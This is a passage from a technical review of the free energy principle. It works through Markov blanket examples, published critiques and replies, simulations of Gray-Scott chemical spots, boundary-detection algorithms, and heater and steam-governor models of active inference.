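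The theorem is correct, but it concerns an average that depends on b alone. The actual internal variable scatters around that average. For the blocks, the scatter has a variance of 1/2, and one can work out how well different quantities estimate ψ:

| Estimate of the external variable | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian estimate, b/2 | 0.50 |
| Zero, whatever happens | 0.75 |
| The mean of the belief assigned to the actual internal state, σ(λ) = λ | 1.00 |

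Reading the belief off the internal block at a given moment is thus less accurate than always guessing zero. The internal block carries some information about the external one, since the best estimate from λ alone, λ/3, has an error of 0.67. But the synchronisation map does not produce that estimate, because it holds for the average internal state and not the actual one.

### One-way coupling

Now let the blanket variable be a sensor that follows an external signal, and the internal variable a recorder that follows the sensor. Nothing flows back:

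$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Again there is no direct coupling between inside and outside. K is no longer symmetric, so one has to solve the steady-state equation entry by entry, starting with the external signal. The result is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 3/2 & 7/8 \\ 1/4 & 7/8 & 15/8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The conditional covariance is

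$$\frac14 - \frac{(1/2)(7/8)}{3/2} = \frac{6}{24} - \frac{7}{24} = -\frac{1}{24}.$$

The sensor is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though everything that reaches the recorder from outside passes through it.

This is consistent with Pearl's rule for chains, by which b separates ψ from λ in the diagram ψ → b → λ, because each letter in Pearl's diagram stands for a single value, while here each stands for a quantity that changes over time. The recorder's present value depends on the sensor's earlier readings. Those readings carry information about the external signal, and the sensor's present reading does not determine them.

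We can calculate the effect exactly. Given the sensor's present reading, the covariance between its reading $s$ units of time ago and the present external signal is $-s e^{-s}/6$. The covariance is negative because if the reading used to be higher than it is now, it has been falling, which suggests that the signal is low. The recorder adds up past readings with weights $e^{-s}$, and adding up the covariances with the same weights gives −1/24.

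The metal blocks also have a history, but the middle block is still a Markov blanket between the outer two. The blocks influence each other equally in both directions, so their steady state is an equilibrium, in which the probability of a configuration depends only on its energy. That energy has no term linking the outer two blocks, which do not touch. In the equation from the previous section, $f(x) = (\Gamma + R)\nabla \ln p(x)$, the circulation $R$ is zero for the blocks but not for the sensor and recorder, where it even links the recorder to the external signal.

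Given the sensor's reading, the signal and recorder still have a small correlation, about −0.04. If both couplings have strength c instead of 1, the conditional covariance is $-c^4/(16 + 8c^2)$, which quickly becomes negligible as c falls. A modeller who needs only an approximate blanket could treat the sensor as one.

However, the exact condition is awkward for an account of minds because it rules out a useful kind of memory. If the blanket's present state screens off the inside from the outside, internal states can't hold information about the present outside that the senses and muscles lack at that moment. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut holds such information, because its brain state is evidence of the nut's location while the nut is out of sight.

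### Two critiques

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that papers on the principle had given two different definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that internal and external states do not act on each other directly, and the other that they are independent in the steady state, conditional on the blanket. They proved that neither definition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables (one of each kind) have only the permitted influences, all of the same strength, but the internal and external states are still dependent given the blanket. In another, the internal and external states do act on each other directly, but a carefully tuned coupling makes them conditionally independent.

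Da Costa and colleagues give an even plainer example of a blanket with direct influence across it. The precision matrix of their three variables has zeros in the corners, so the middle variable, b, is a blanket. Yet the external and internal variables act on each other with a strength of 2, four times as strongly as either acts on b. A statistical blanket can therefore exist without a physical barrier, which is the reverse of the sensor example, where there is a barrier but no blanket.

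Biehl and colleagues also disproved the free energy lemma from Friston's 2013 paper. Friston claimed that one can always write the motion of internal and active states as a descent on free energy, with beliefs that depend on the momentary internal state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such beliefs exist, and showed that where they do exist, they can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior.

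The theorem of Da Costa and colleagues avoids this criticism because it uses the average internal state. Biehl and colleagues ask whether the internal states in such versions really encode the belief. The average internal state is a function of the blanket, so it contains no information that the blanket lacks. For the metal blocks, it is half the temperature of the middle block, so an observer could calculate it without measuring the internal block. The actual state may be closer to the average in a system with many internal variables whose noise averages out, but the theorem does not require this.

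Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems with weak couplings more generally. They expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strength. The blanket holds at first order. At second order, inside and outside become dependent wherever the same blanket variable acts on both, unless several such contributions cancel. They conclude that exact blankets arise only for a narrow range of couplings. The derivation of the free energy principle they examine also requires no circulation between external, sensory, active and internal states. In their systems, this makes the exchange between agent and environment symmetric, which they consider very unusual for living things.

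Their most serious objection is that the literature had treated the average flow of a variable as the same thing as the rate of change of its average. The metal blocks show the difference. Over all the moments when the middle block has temperature b, the external block's temperature averages b/2, and its average flow is $-2(b/2) + b = 0$, whatever the value of b. But b is changing at an average rate of −b, so the average external temperature, b/2, moves towards zero at an average rate of −b/2.

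The average flow and the rate of change of the average state can even have opposite signs. Aguilera and colleagues give an example with one external and one blanket variable that spiral in towards zero together. When b = 1, the average flow of the external variable is about +1.15, away from zero, while the average external state changes at about −0.05, towards zero. So even in a linear system, we can't infer from the average flow descending the free energy that the system behaves as if it were minimising free energy, because that inference leaves out how the blanket state arose and how it is changing.

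### Narrowing the principle

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the two definitions are independent but reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. They also give conditions on the flow that guarantee that a system does. The main condition is that no circulation links the external and sensory states to the active and internal states. Circulation within each pair is allowed, so sensory states can still act directly on internal ones.

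This restores the blanket, and with it the inference theorem, but for fewer systems. In a three-variable system with equal noise, if no circulation links the internal variable to the other two, the internal variable must act on the blanket exactly as strongly as the blanket acts on it. This excludes the sensor and recorder, because the recorder does not act back on the sensor. Yet such a recorder is about the simplest device that anyone would describe as registering the state of its surroundings.

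Friston and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is active, and the height of the column is internal. They say that the conditions hold because someone who knows the volume learns nothing more about the height from the air temperature. That is right if the height follows the volume instantly, and their description leaves out any lags. But if each stage lags a little behind the one before and has some noise of its own, the thermometer is a longer version of the sensor and recorder. With the same rates and noise as before, the conditional covariance between air temperature and height is about −0.014 rather than zero, so the conditions fail.

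Once the conditions are part of the definition, the principle cannot fail for the things it covers. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a 2024 review of the theory, accepts this and compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw of a ball but not instructions for throwing one. On this view, the mathematics cannot be refuted, but one can still test whether a given class of real things meets the definition.

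Friston and colleagues reply to the objection about averages that the system can be interpreted as performing inference only in expectation, much as neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. This reply drops the claim that any single course of events is inference. Aguilera and colleagues answer that we can learn little about an individual from such an average. For example, organisms in some environment may on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, but we cannot predict from this what a particular animal will do next.

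Friston and colleagues also accept that the belief can be arbitrarily far from the posterior. They argue that only changes in the divergence matter, because adding a constant to the free energy does not alter its slope, and so does not alter the descent. But if the divergence is large and constant, the belief is still wrong, and they grant that the divergence is not guaranteed to be constant.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, take a similar position on the dispute about averages. They acknowledge that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow of a system's most likely state, and they call the critics' reading more adequate. But they argue that the critics misinterpret the gradients and minima of surprisal and free energy.

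### Approximate blankets in large systems

Another line of reply is that three or four variables are too few. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, first work out exactly when an absence of direct coupling gives a blanket. For a Gaussian steady state in which no circulation links the external and sensory states to the active and internal states, the condition is

$$\sum_{s} R_{\psi s}\,\Pi_{s\lambda} = 0,$$

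where the sum runs over the sensory variables. Each term multiplies the circulation between the outside and a sensory variable by the statistical link between that variable and the inside. If there is no circulation between different variables at all, the condition always holds. For nonlinear systems they add a requirement that the circulation between two variables should not depend on a third.

They then argue that the condition is easy to meet in large systems. If most things interact only with their neighbours, both R and Π consist mostly of zeros, and the non-zero entries of one will rarely line up with those of the other. They note that this depends on whether real systems are local in the required sense. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a 2022 overview of the field, goes further, concluding that blankets are rare in small systems but "ubiquitous in appropriately large ones". It relies on results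 showing that systems come closer to meeting the condition on the precision matrix as the number of variables grows. Dalton Sakthivadivel, who developed this approach, calls such approximate blankets "weak".

The thermometer gives this some support. It has two variables between inside and outside, whereas the sensor and recorder example has one, and the conditional correlation shrinks from −0.039 to −0.013, so the thicker blanket works better. But the improvement comes from the greater distance between inside and outside, not from the size of the system. Adding a million variables elsewhere would not change the −1/24 between signal and recorder, as long as none of them acted on the signal, sensor or recorder. The entries of R and Π also don't fall in random places. Sensory variables connect the outside to the inside, so the two kinds of link are most likely to coincide there.

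An approximate blanket restores an approximate version of the theorem, in which the belief is close to the posterior. But there is then no clear criterion for having a blanket. Someone has to decide how much leftover dependence is acceptable, so an organism's boundary becomes a matter of degree.

### Blankets over whole histories

The sensor failed as a blanket because its present value does not include its past values. An obvious repair, used in some later versions of the principle, is to condition on the blanket's entire history up to the present. Given every sensor reading so far, the recorder's value depends only on its own noise, so it carries no further information about the external signal, and the conditional covariance is exactly zero.

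This works for any system with the four-way split in which the noise in each variable is independent. The probability of a whole history is a product of one factor per variable, each giving the probability of the noise needed to produce that variable's path. The factors for external and sensory states do not involve internal states, and the factors for active and internal states do not involve external ones. Once the history of the blanket is known, the product therefore splits into a part for external states and a part for internal states, apart from any dependence in the starting state. The argument does not require linear equations or a steady state. It also allows for the squirrel's memory, because what the squirrel remembers about the nut came in through its senses.

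The metal blocks, however, no longer have a Markov blanket. The middle block responds to both of its neighbours, which makes it a collider, like the alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Its history shows roughly how warm the two end blocks are in total, so given that history, if one end block is warmer, the other is probably cooler.

| Covariance of inside and outside | Nothing known | Present value of b known | Full history of b known |
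|---|---|---|---|
| Metal blocks (reciprocal) | 1/4 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Sensor and recorder (one-way) | 1/4 | −1/24 ≈ −0.042 | 0 |

The blocks have a blanket over histories if the modeller describes the middle block as two layers, each touching only one of the end blocks. The outer layer is then sensory and the inner layer active. Whether the blanket exists therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes the block, which was one of the complaints Bruineberg and colleagues made about the knee-jerk reflex.

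The repair also changes the inference theorem, which now needs a synchronisation map from average internal histories to average external histories. The blanket is no longer a state the system is in at any moment. A suitable pattern of influences is enough to create this kind of blanket, so almost any device with separate inputs and outputs has one, which makes it harder to say what is special about agents.

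Da Costa and colleagues propose a test on real organisms, which they call an outstanding challenge. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, surroundings, sensors and muscles over time, then check for conditional independence and a synchronisation map. They would have to choose beforehand between present values and histories, because the choice can reverse the answer.

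## Self-replicating chemical spots

A simulation is easier to record than an animal because the computer holds the value of every variable at every moment. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), Pearson looked for conditional independence in simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. He had described these spots in *Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (1993). Friston found a single clump in his soup, whereas the chemical model produces thousands of spots, enough to estimate how strongly the inside of a spot depends on the outside.

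### The Gray-Scott model

Two chemicals, U and V, diffuse across a flat surface. One molecule of U and two of V react to give three of V, so V multiplies by consuming U. V also decays into an inert product, while a steady feed supplies fresh U and washes both chemicals away. If u and v are the concentrations,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\nabla^2 u - uv^2 + \phi(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\nabla^2 v + uv^2 - (\phi+k)v.$$

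The terms with $D_u$ and $D_v$ describe diffusion, $uv^2$ is the reaction rate, φ is the feed rate and k is the decay rate of V. The change at each point depends only on the concentrations there and immediately around it, so all influence is short-range, as Friston's argument requires.

At the settings that produce spots, V cannot last in an evenly mixed solution. A spot survives because U keeps diffusing in from its surroundings. As the spot grows, too little U reaches the centre, the V there dies out, and two spots remain. Where many spots crowd together, they run short of U and die at almost the same time, leaving a gap that the surrounding spots multiply to fill. The equations contain no noise, but at some settings the motion is chaotic, which supplies the variation that a statistical test needs. In 1993 Pearson found that a tiny difference between two copies of the system grew by a factor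 of about 2.7 every 660 time steps, roughly the time a spot takes to reproduce.

*Motility at the origin of life* (2013) had already used the spots as a simple example of structures that are individuated and precarious, meaning that each is a distinct thing that would disappear if the processes supporting it stopped. In that respect they resemble organisms more than stones or crystals do. But the spots have no membrane, so anyone looking for a Markov blanket has to decide which variables make up the boundary.

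### Conditioning on the boundary

To tell the spots apart, Pearson used the watershed method, which treats the concentration of V as a landscape turned upside down so that its peaks become hollows, floods it, and draws a border wherever the water from two hollows would meet. He collected 96,315 observations of spots from one long run and reduced each to a few numbers. One summarises the interior, another gives the concentration of V in a ring 24 pixels wide outside the border (a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels), and two more give the fluxes, or flows, of U and V across the border. These fluxes include all the material that a spot exchanges with its neighbours by diffusion, so they are an obvious candidate for the blanket.

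Pearson tested three conditions: that the boundary changes slowly, that exchange across it has a direction, and that the inside and outside are independent given the boundary. The slowness condition held when he measured it from the spots' positions, but a stricter comparison was inconclusive. The exchange did have a direction, which was almost certain because the reaction uses up U and makes V inside the spot. He calls the resemblance to sensory and active states only a suggestive analogy.

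The interior and exterior were not conditionally independent given the flux. Their correlation was about −0.24, and it was still −0.19 after conditioning on the flux, which removed only about 38% of their shared variance. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, which is zero only if the two are independent. The last column of the table gives the correlation at which two normally distributed variables would have the same mutual information.

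| Already known | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentration at the boundary | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux adds a dependence between the inside and outside because the flux is a collider, like the burglary alarm. Suppose the flux were the concentration inside the border minus the concentration outside. If the flux is 0.1 and the inside is at 0.3, the outside must be at 0.2, even if the two were previously independent. For a given flux, a higher concentration inside would go with a higher one outside. This positive relationship would offset the original negative correlation, so some of the fall from −0.24 to −0.19 may be cancellation rather than screening. Using the concentration at the boundary avoids most of this problem but removes only about a fifth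 of the dependence.

The watershed method draws each border relative to the neighbouring spots, which could create a dependence, so Pearson repeated the analysis with a fixed threshold, counting any connected patch with enough V as a spot. Conditioning on the flux again raised the shared information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The correlation was less robust. With touching spots included, it was only about a third as strong as under the watershed method. Under the watershed method, it was also weak in the youngest third of spots, at about −0.10, and roughly four times stronger in older ones, so the dependence seems to build up over a spot's life.

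### A thicker band

Pearson next added a band of the surrounding field to the blanket and measured the dependence between the interior and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this with disks of the same size in places without a spot.

| Width of band | No band, only flux | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
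| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative values are estimation error. A band about as thick as the spot's radius screens the interior almost completely from the outside. This fits Friston's claim that short-range influence produces blankets, and the later view that approximate blankets are common in large systems.

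But the empty disks also have blankets, and thinner ones. Diffusion makes neighbouring concentrations so similar that the outer part of a band nearly determines the value just beyond it. A noisy copy of the exterior variable, used in place of the band, screened the inside from the outside just as well. Pearson concludes that the screening is a property of the chemical field and is no evidence that a spot infers anything. The spots differ only in that their dependence on the outside reaches about 8 pixels further than that of an empty disk. If blankets are this common, having one cannot distinguish an agent from the medium around it.

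Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the exterior as the hidden cause, the flux as the observation, and a function of the interior as the belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, which was the life cycle he had originally hoped to find. A much cruder quantity, the squared difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93).

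The divergence between the belief and the posterior contributed a median of only 0.01 nats to the free energy, which was therefore almost entirely the surprisal of the flux. The inward flux of U equals what the spot consumes minus what the feed supplies inside it. One can calculate the free energy in the same way whether or not a spot infers anything, and Pearson insists that "a fit counts only if it could have failed were the hypothesis false".

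### What the negative result covers

Pearson used summaries of the chemical fields. If the complete interior and exterior were independent given the flux measurements, any summaries of them would be too, so a dependence between the summaries rules out the flux measurements as a blanket. It does not rule out a more detailed blanket, such as a record of the flux at every point around the border. The success of the thick band does not show that the complete fields are independent given the band, because the summaries may miss a remaining dependence.

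The test also covers only a single instant. The sensor in the previous section was not a blanket at an instant but was one over its whole history, and the same might be true of some boundary here. Friston's theory assumes random noise, which these equations lack, and Pearson studied only one setting of one model. He claims only that the thin boundaries he tried are not blankets, which leaves open whether the spots have other blankets.

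A defender of the principle can reply that it covers only systems that satisfy its definition, as Friston and colleagues did in response to linear counterexamples. That reply is consistent, but it means the principle does not apply to these spots under the boundaries one would naturally draw. It would apply only if the boundary were a thick band, and then it would also apply to the empty disks, if they meet its other conditions.

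### Blankets by degree

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, proposes that blankets come in degrees. The strength of a blanket b between internal states λ and external states ψ is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{I(\lambda;\psi \mid b)}{I(\lambda;\psi)},$$

where I stands for mutual information. An exact blanket scores 1, and a variable that removes none of the dependence scores 0. To estimate the score at a point in space, Possati treats a small disc around it as the inside, a ring around the disc as the blanket and everything further away as the outside. Repeating this at every point gives a map of "blanket density".

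On this scale, the middle metal block in the previous section scores 1 and the sensor about 0.95. The concentration at the boundary of Pearson's spots scores 0.19, and the flux scores −0.73. Possati asserts that conditioning cannot increase mutual information, which would rule out a negative score, but the burglary alarm is a counterexample. Elsewhere he acknowledges the problem and clips the score to keep it between 0 and 1. Clipping would hide what Pearson found, because the flux would then score 0, like a variable that has no effect.

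Possati also argues that an agent cannot infer anything where the density is 1, because the blanket then cuts it off from its surroundings. This confuses conditional independence with isolation. The middle block is an exact blanket, but the temperatures of the two end blocks still have a correlation of 1/3. The score is still useful for reporting how good an approximate blanket is, as long as it is not clipped. It does not identify agents, since an empty disk with a wide enough ring would score close to 1.

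### Learning where the boundary is

Pearson had to find each spot before he could test its boundary. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, an online essay, presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that this is a general problem. If the variables in a model describe fixed places, and an agent turns left or right depending on what it senses, no fixed set of variables will surround only the agent. The variables could instead travel with the agent, as the temperature of its skin does, but a model built from those already contains the agent, so the blanket doesn't help find it.

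Jeff Beck replied in a comment that blankets can move and exchange matter with their surroundings. He added that an object is defined by the statistics of its blanket, not just by having one, because every variable has a blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) turned this idea into an algorithm that learns from data which parts of a scene are object, boundary and environment.

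The data are measurements of many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse. The model explains them with three groups of hidden variables, for the environment (ψ), the boundary (b) and the object (λ). Apart from a constant and some noise, the hidden variables at each step are those of the step before multiplied by the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{\psi\psi} & A_{\psi b} & 0 \\ A_{b\psi} & A_{bb} & A_{b\lambda} \\ 0 & A_{\lambda b} & A_{\lambda\lambda} \end{pmatrix}.$$

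The zeros prevent the object and the environment from influencing each other directly. Each element also has a label that determines which group of hidden variables drives its measurements. The boundary moves because labels can change over time. An element cannot pass from environment to object without first being part of the boundary.

The program alternates between estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the parameters of the model, lowering the variational free energy as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the lowest free energy. This free energy measures how well their model fits the data, and the object itself need not be inferring anything.

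They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems:

- Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls that pass on a swing by colliding. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly around collisions. Its second most common answer made the resting balls the boundary, a ball swinging on one side the object, and a ball swinging on the other side the environment.
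- On a burning fuse, the object was the flame and the boundary was the front and back of the reaction zone. Some runs instead made the burnt part of the fuse the object, but these had a higher free energy.
- The Lorenz system, whose equations Friston had used for his particles, is a single point that circles in one region and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in transit.
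- In Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation, particles gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus.

The fuse example addresses critics' old objection that the theory could not describe flames. Friston had said in 2013 that a candle flame has no Markov blanket. If labels can move, the flame can stay the same object while the material in it changes. When an older method with fixed labels was applied to the cradle, it picked out the middle ball however the balls were moving.

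The Lorenz result is harder to interpret as finding an object. It involves only one point, so the labels divide that point's history into periods and do not separate an inside from an outside. In the fuse example, the hidden variable for the environment tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own variable did. Beck and Ramstead take this as a reason not to centre every model on the agent.

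### Test or use

The algorithm infers the location of the boundary at each moment, which the modeller does not specify. It cannot show that there is no blanket structure, because the zeros that impose this structure are in the matrix before any data are used. Beck and Ramstead write that the presence of a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system "and nothing else", and that choosing among the many possible divisions requires a principle from outside the free energy principle. They use parsimony, by which the best labels are those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

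The zeros in the matrix do not guarantee a blanket, even inside the fitted model. Beck and Ramstead argue that the object and environment are independent given the boundary's whole history. But the matrix allows a boundary variable to respond to both sides, as the middle metal block does, and then the independence can fail.

Beck and Ramstead judge the results mainly by whether they match human intuition, and warn that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear equations treat any nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data the labels soon become equally uncertain everywhere. This makes it hard to check the labels by the standard Beck and Ramstead recommend, that a good label makes future observations less surprising.

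Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts the method for design by adding a designer's requirements to the quantity that the algorithm optimises. He tests a simplified version on simulated cups, each described by 30 points. From the same readings of a double-walled cup, it produced a boundary of 3 points with the requirements for an espresso cup and 21 points with those for a travel mug. That may suit a designer, but the boundary is not a discovery about the cup, because it changes with the designer's requirements while the cup stays the same.

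Finding the best-fitting blanket therefore uses the idea without testing it. One test would be to fit the model with and without the blocks of zeros and compare how well each version predicts new measurements. Another would be to take the algorithm's labels and measure the remaining dependence between object and environment, as Pearson did for his spots, with empty regions as a control.

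## A room heater and a steam-engine governor

An algorithm can propose a boundary, but the theory also includes a claim about perception and action inside that boundary. A room heater is convenient for examining this claim because it is easy to see where the heater ends and how it works.

### A heater that expects 20 degrees

Suppose a heater has a thermometer that reads s degrees, and an internal variable m that we treat as its belief about the room's temperature. Its generative model has two parts. The temperature lies around 20 degrees, with a variance of 1, and the thermometer shows the temperature plus an error, also with a variance of 1. Apart from constants, the free energy is

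$$F = \tfrac12 (s-m)^2 + \tfrac12 (m-20)^2.$$

The first term penalises a belief that disagrees with the thermometer, and the second penalises a belief that disagrees with the expectation. In continuous time, perception and action both move down the slope of F. If a is the heater's power,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial m} = (s-m) + (20-m), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = \frac{ds}{da}\,(m-s).$$

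The heater's power does not appear in the free energy F, so it affects F only by changing the thermometer reading. Likewise, a body's movements affect its free energy only by changing what it senses. In *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016), the brain predicts the sensory signals from the eye muscles and sends these predictions to reflexes in the brainstem, which move the eye until the signals match.

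If the thermometer reads 16, perception settles at m = 18, halfway between the reading and the expectation of 20, where the free energy is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. Revising the belief cannot lower it further, because 4 is also the surprisal of the reading (again apart from constants), but action can lower it by changing the reading. Because the belief is 2 degrees above the reading, the heater raises its power and the room warms. The belief rises too, staying halfway between the reading and 20, until both reach 20 and the free energy is zero. A real heater would revise its belief and adjust its power at the same time, but it would end up in the same state.

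If the expectation is weaker, with a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 0.1 instead of 1, the second term of F shrinks to a tenth of its size, and at a reading of 16 the belief falls to about 16.4. The belief is now close to the reading, so the gap that drives the power up is only 0.36 degrees instead of 2. If nothing else disturbs the room, it still reaches 20, but takes 5.5 times as long. The difference matters more if the weather is steadily getting colder. The last column of the table shows how far below 20 the room stays when the weather cools at a rate that would keep the room 1 degree below 20 with the original heater.

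| Precision of the expectation | Belief when the thermometer reads 16 | Gap that drives action | Shortfall in a steadily cooling room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.4 | 0.36 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 19.96 | 3.96 | 0.5 |

In active inference, a goal is a confident prediction. The system gives up a weak prediction when evidence contradicts it, but it barely changes a strong one and acts to change the evidence instead. *Inference to the Best Prediction* describes the predictions that matter here as those that enable control and keep the body's vital quantities in range, which may not be the most accurate.

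A goal can also be a whole movement. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated arm whose generative model predicts that different locations will attract its finger one after another. Forces on the joints reduce the difference between the predicted and the felt movement, and the finger traces something like handwriting. One internal variable responds to down-strokes but not up-strokes, and does so with a slight delay even when the simulated agent only watches the movement.

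"Prediction" has an unusual sense here, because people normally revise a prediction that keeps failing. If the heater learned from experience in this way, then after a winter at 16 degrees it would predict 16 and stop heating. The designer has to keep the number 20 fixed to prevent this, so 20 is effectively a setting. When perception is fast, m − s is half of 20 − s, so under the rule for action the heater raises its power at a rate proportional to how far the room is below 20. Engineers call this integral control, and they can design it without mentioning belief.

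### The governor's equations as inference

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle, which carries two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the device famous in cognitive science in 1995, as *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, represent it with a symbol, and use that symbol to work out a correction. The governor uses no symbols, and van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like governors than like computers.

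Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave this standard example of a system without representations a generative model. They started from the textbook mechanics. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n the gear ratio, l the length of the arms, M the mass of a ball, b the friction, g the acceleration of gravity, I the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, G the load on the engine and k a constant for the valve. Then

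$$\ddot\theta = (n\omega)^2\sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - \frac{b}{M}\dot\theta, \qquad I\dot\omega = k\cos\theta - G.$$

The arms rest at the angle θ₀ where the engine's torque balances the load, so cos θ₀ = G/k. Near that angle, the engine's speed changes at the rate

$$\dot\omega \approx -\frac{k}{I}\sin\theta_0\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The aim is to derive this last equation from free energy. Baltieri and colleagues treat the arm angle as an observation of a hidden state x of the engine, and write the generative model

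$$\theta = x + z, \qquad x' = -\alpha(x-\theta_0) + w,$$

where z and w are random errors and α sets how quickly the hidden state is supposed to return to θ₀. If $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are the precisions of the two errors, and the belief m is not expected to be moving, the free energy is, apart from constants,

$$F = \tfrac12\left[\pi_z(\theta-m)^2 + \pi_w\alpha^2(m-\theta_0)^2\right].$$

This is the heater's free energy with an angle in place of a temperature, and $\pi_w\alpha^2$ is the precision of the expectation. Baltieri and colleagues make α very large, so the belief goes almost immediately to θ₀ and stays there. Only the equation for action remains:

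$$\dot a = -k_a\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial a}\,\pi_z\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

They then set the learning rate $k_a$ to 1, the precision $\pi_z$ to k/I, and the effect of action on the angle, ∂θ/∂a, to sin θ₀. With these choices, the "action" changes at exactly the same rate as the engine's speed, and one can read the machine as an agent that acts to make its arm angle match its prediction.

The derivation is correct, but it depends heavily on the choice of constants. It recovers only one of the two equations of motion, the one for the engine. Baltieri and colleagues note that one could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The expected angle also depends on the load, so it is not a setting of the governor. The mechanics gives $n^2\omega_0^2 = gk/(lG)$ for the resting speed ω₀, so a load that is 10% heavier slows the engine by about 5%. An engineer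 would call this a failure to hold the speed, but in the inference reading the governor has changed its prediction and fulfilled the new one.

The mechanics also explains when governors "hunt", which the inference reading leaves open. In hunting, the arms and the engine swing back and forth ever more widely. The equations of motion imply that this happens when friction is too low, specifically when b/M is less than 2G/(Iω₀). The free energy then grows with the swings, although the equation for action is the same as before, because the derivation treats the angle as responding directly to action, when in fact the arms take time to move. Baltieri and colleagues mention in a footnote that the engine has to meet the usual stability criteria, which come from the mechanics.

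They call it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the error terms and the large α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They compare this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying Coulomb's law. They recommend active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience, and Bruineberg later defended this instrumentalist attitude in the dispute about the soup. But they argue that the description may explain little about cognition if virtually any system fits it.

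### The triviality argument

If fitting the description were enough to make something a perceiver or an agent, a governor would be one, and hardly anyone believes that it is. So the fact that a brain fits the description does not by itself explain why the brain perceives and acts.

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, make a broader version of this charge. In their view, the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing a Markov blanket. Once a blanket separates an inside from an outside, one can call the inside a belief and the outside its object, whatever the system is. They add that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

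The heater illustrates the second complaint. Its rule for action contains ds/da, the effect of its power on its thermometer. If the sign of that term were wrong, the heater would turn itself down in a cold room. The designer knows that heating a room raises the thermometer's reading, and builds this in, along with the assumption that the thermometer measures the room's temperature. An animal has to acquire both kinds of knowledge through evolution or learning, and they are much of what a theory of perception and action should explain. Some active inference models do learn such relationships from data, so the complaint applies more strongly to the heater and the governor than to the method as a whole.

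In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja and colleagues, Maxwell Ramstead accepts that their argument is valid but holds that one of its premises is false and that work published since then answers their concerns. The title refers to a saying among philosophers that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Two people can agree that governors infer if the theory is right, but one accepts the theory and concludes that governors infer, while the other denies that they infer and rejects the theory. Friston and his co-authors are often willing to reason the first way, and present the principle as a method that applies to any "thing" and "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology".

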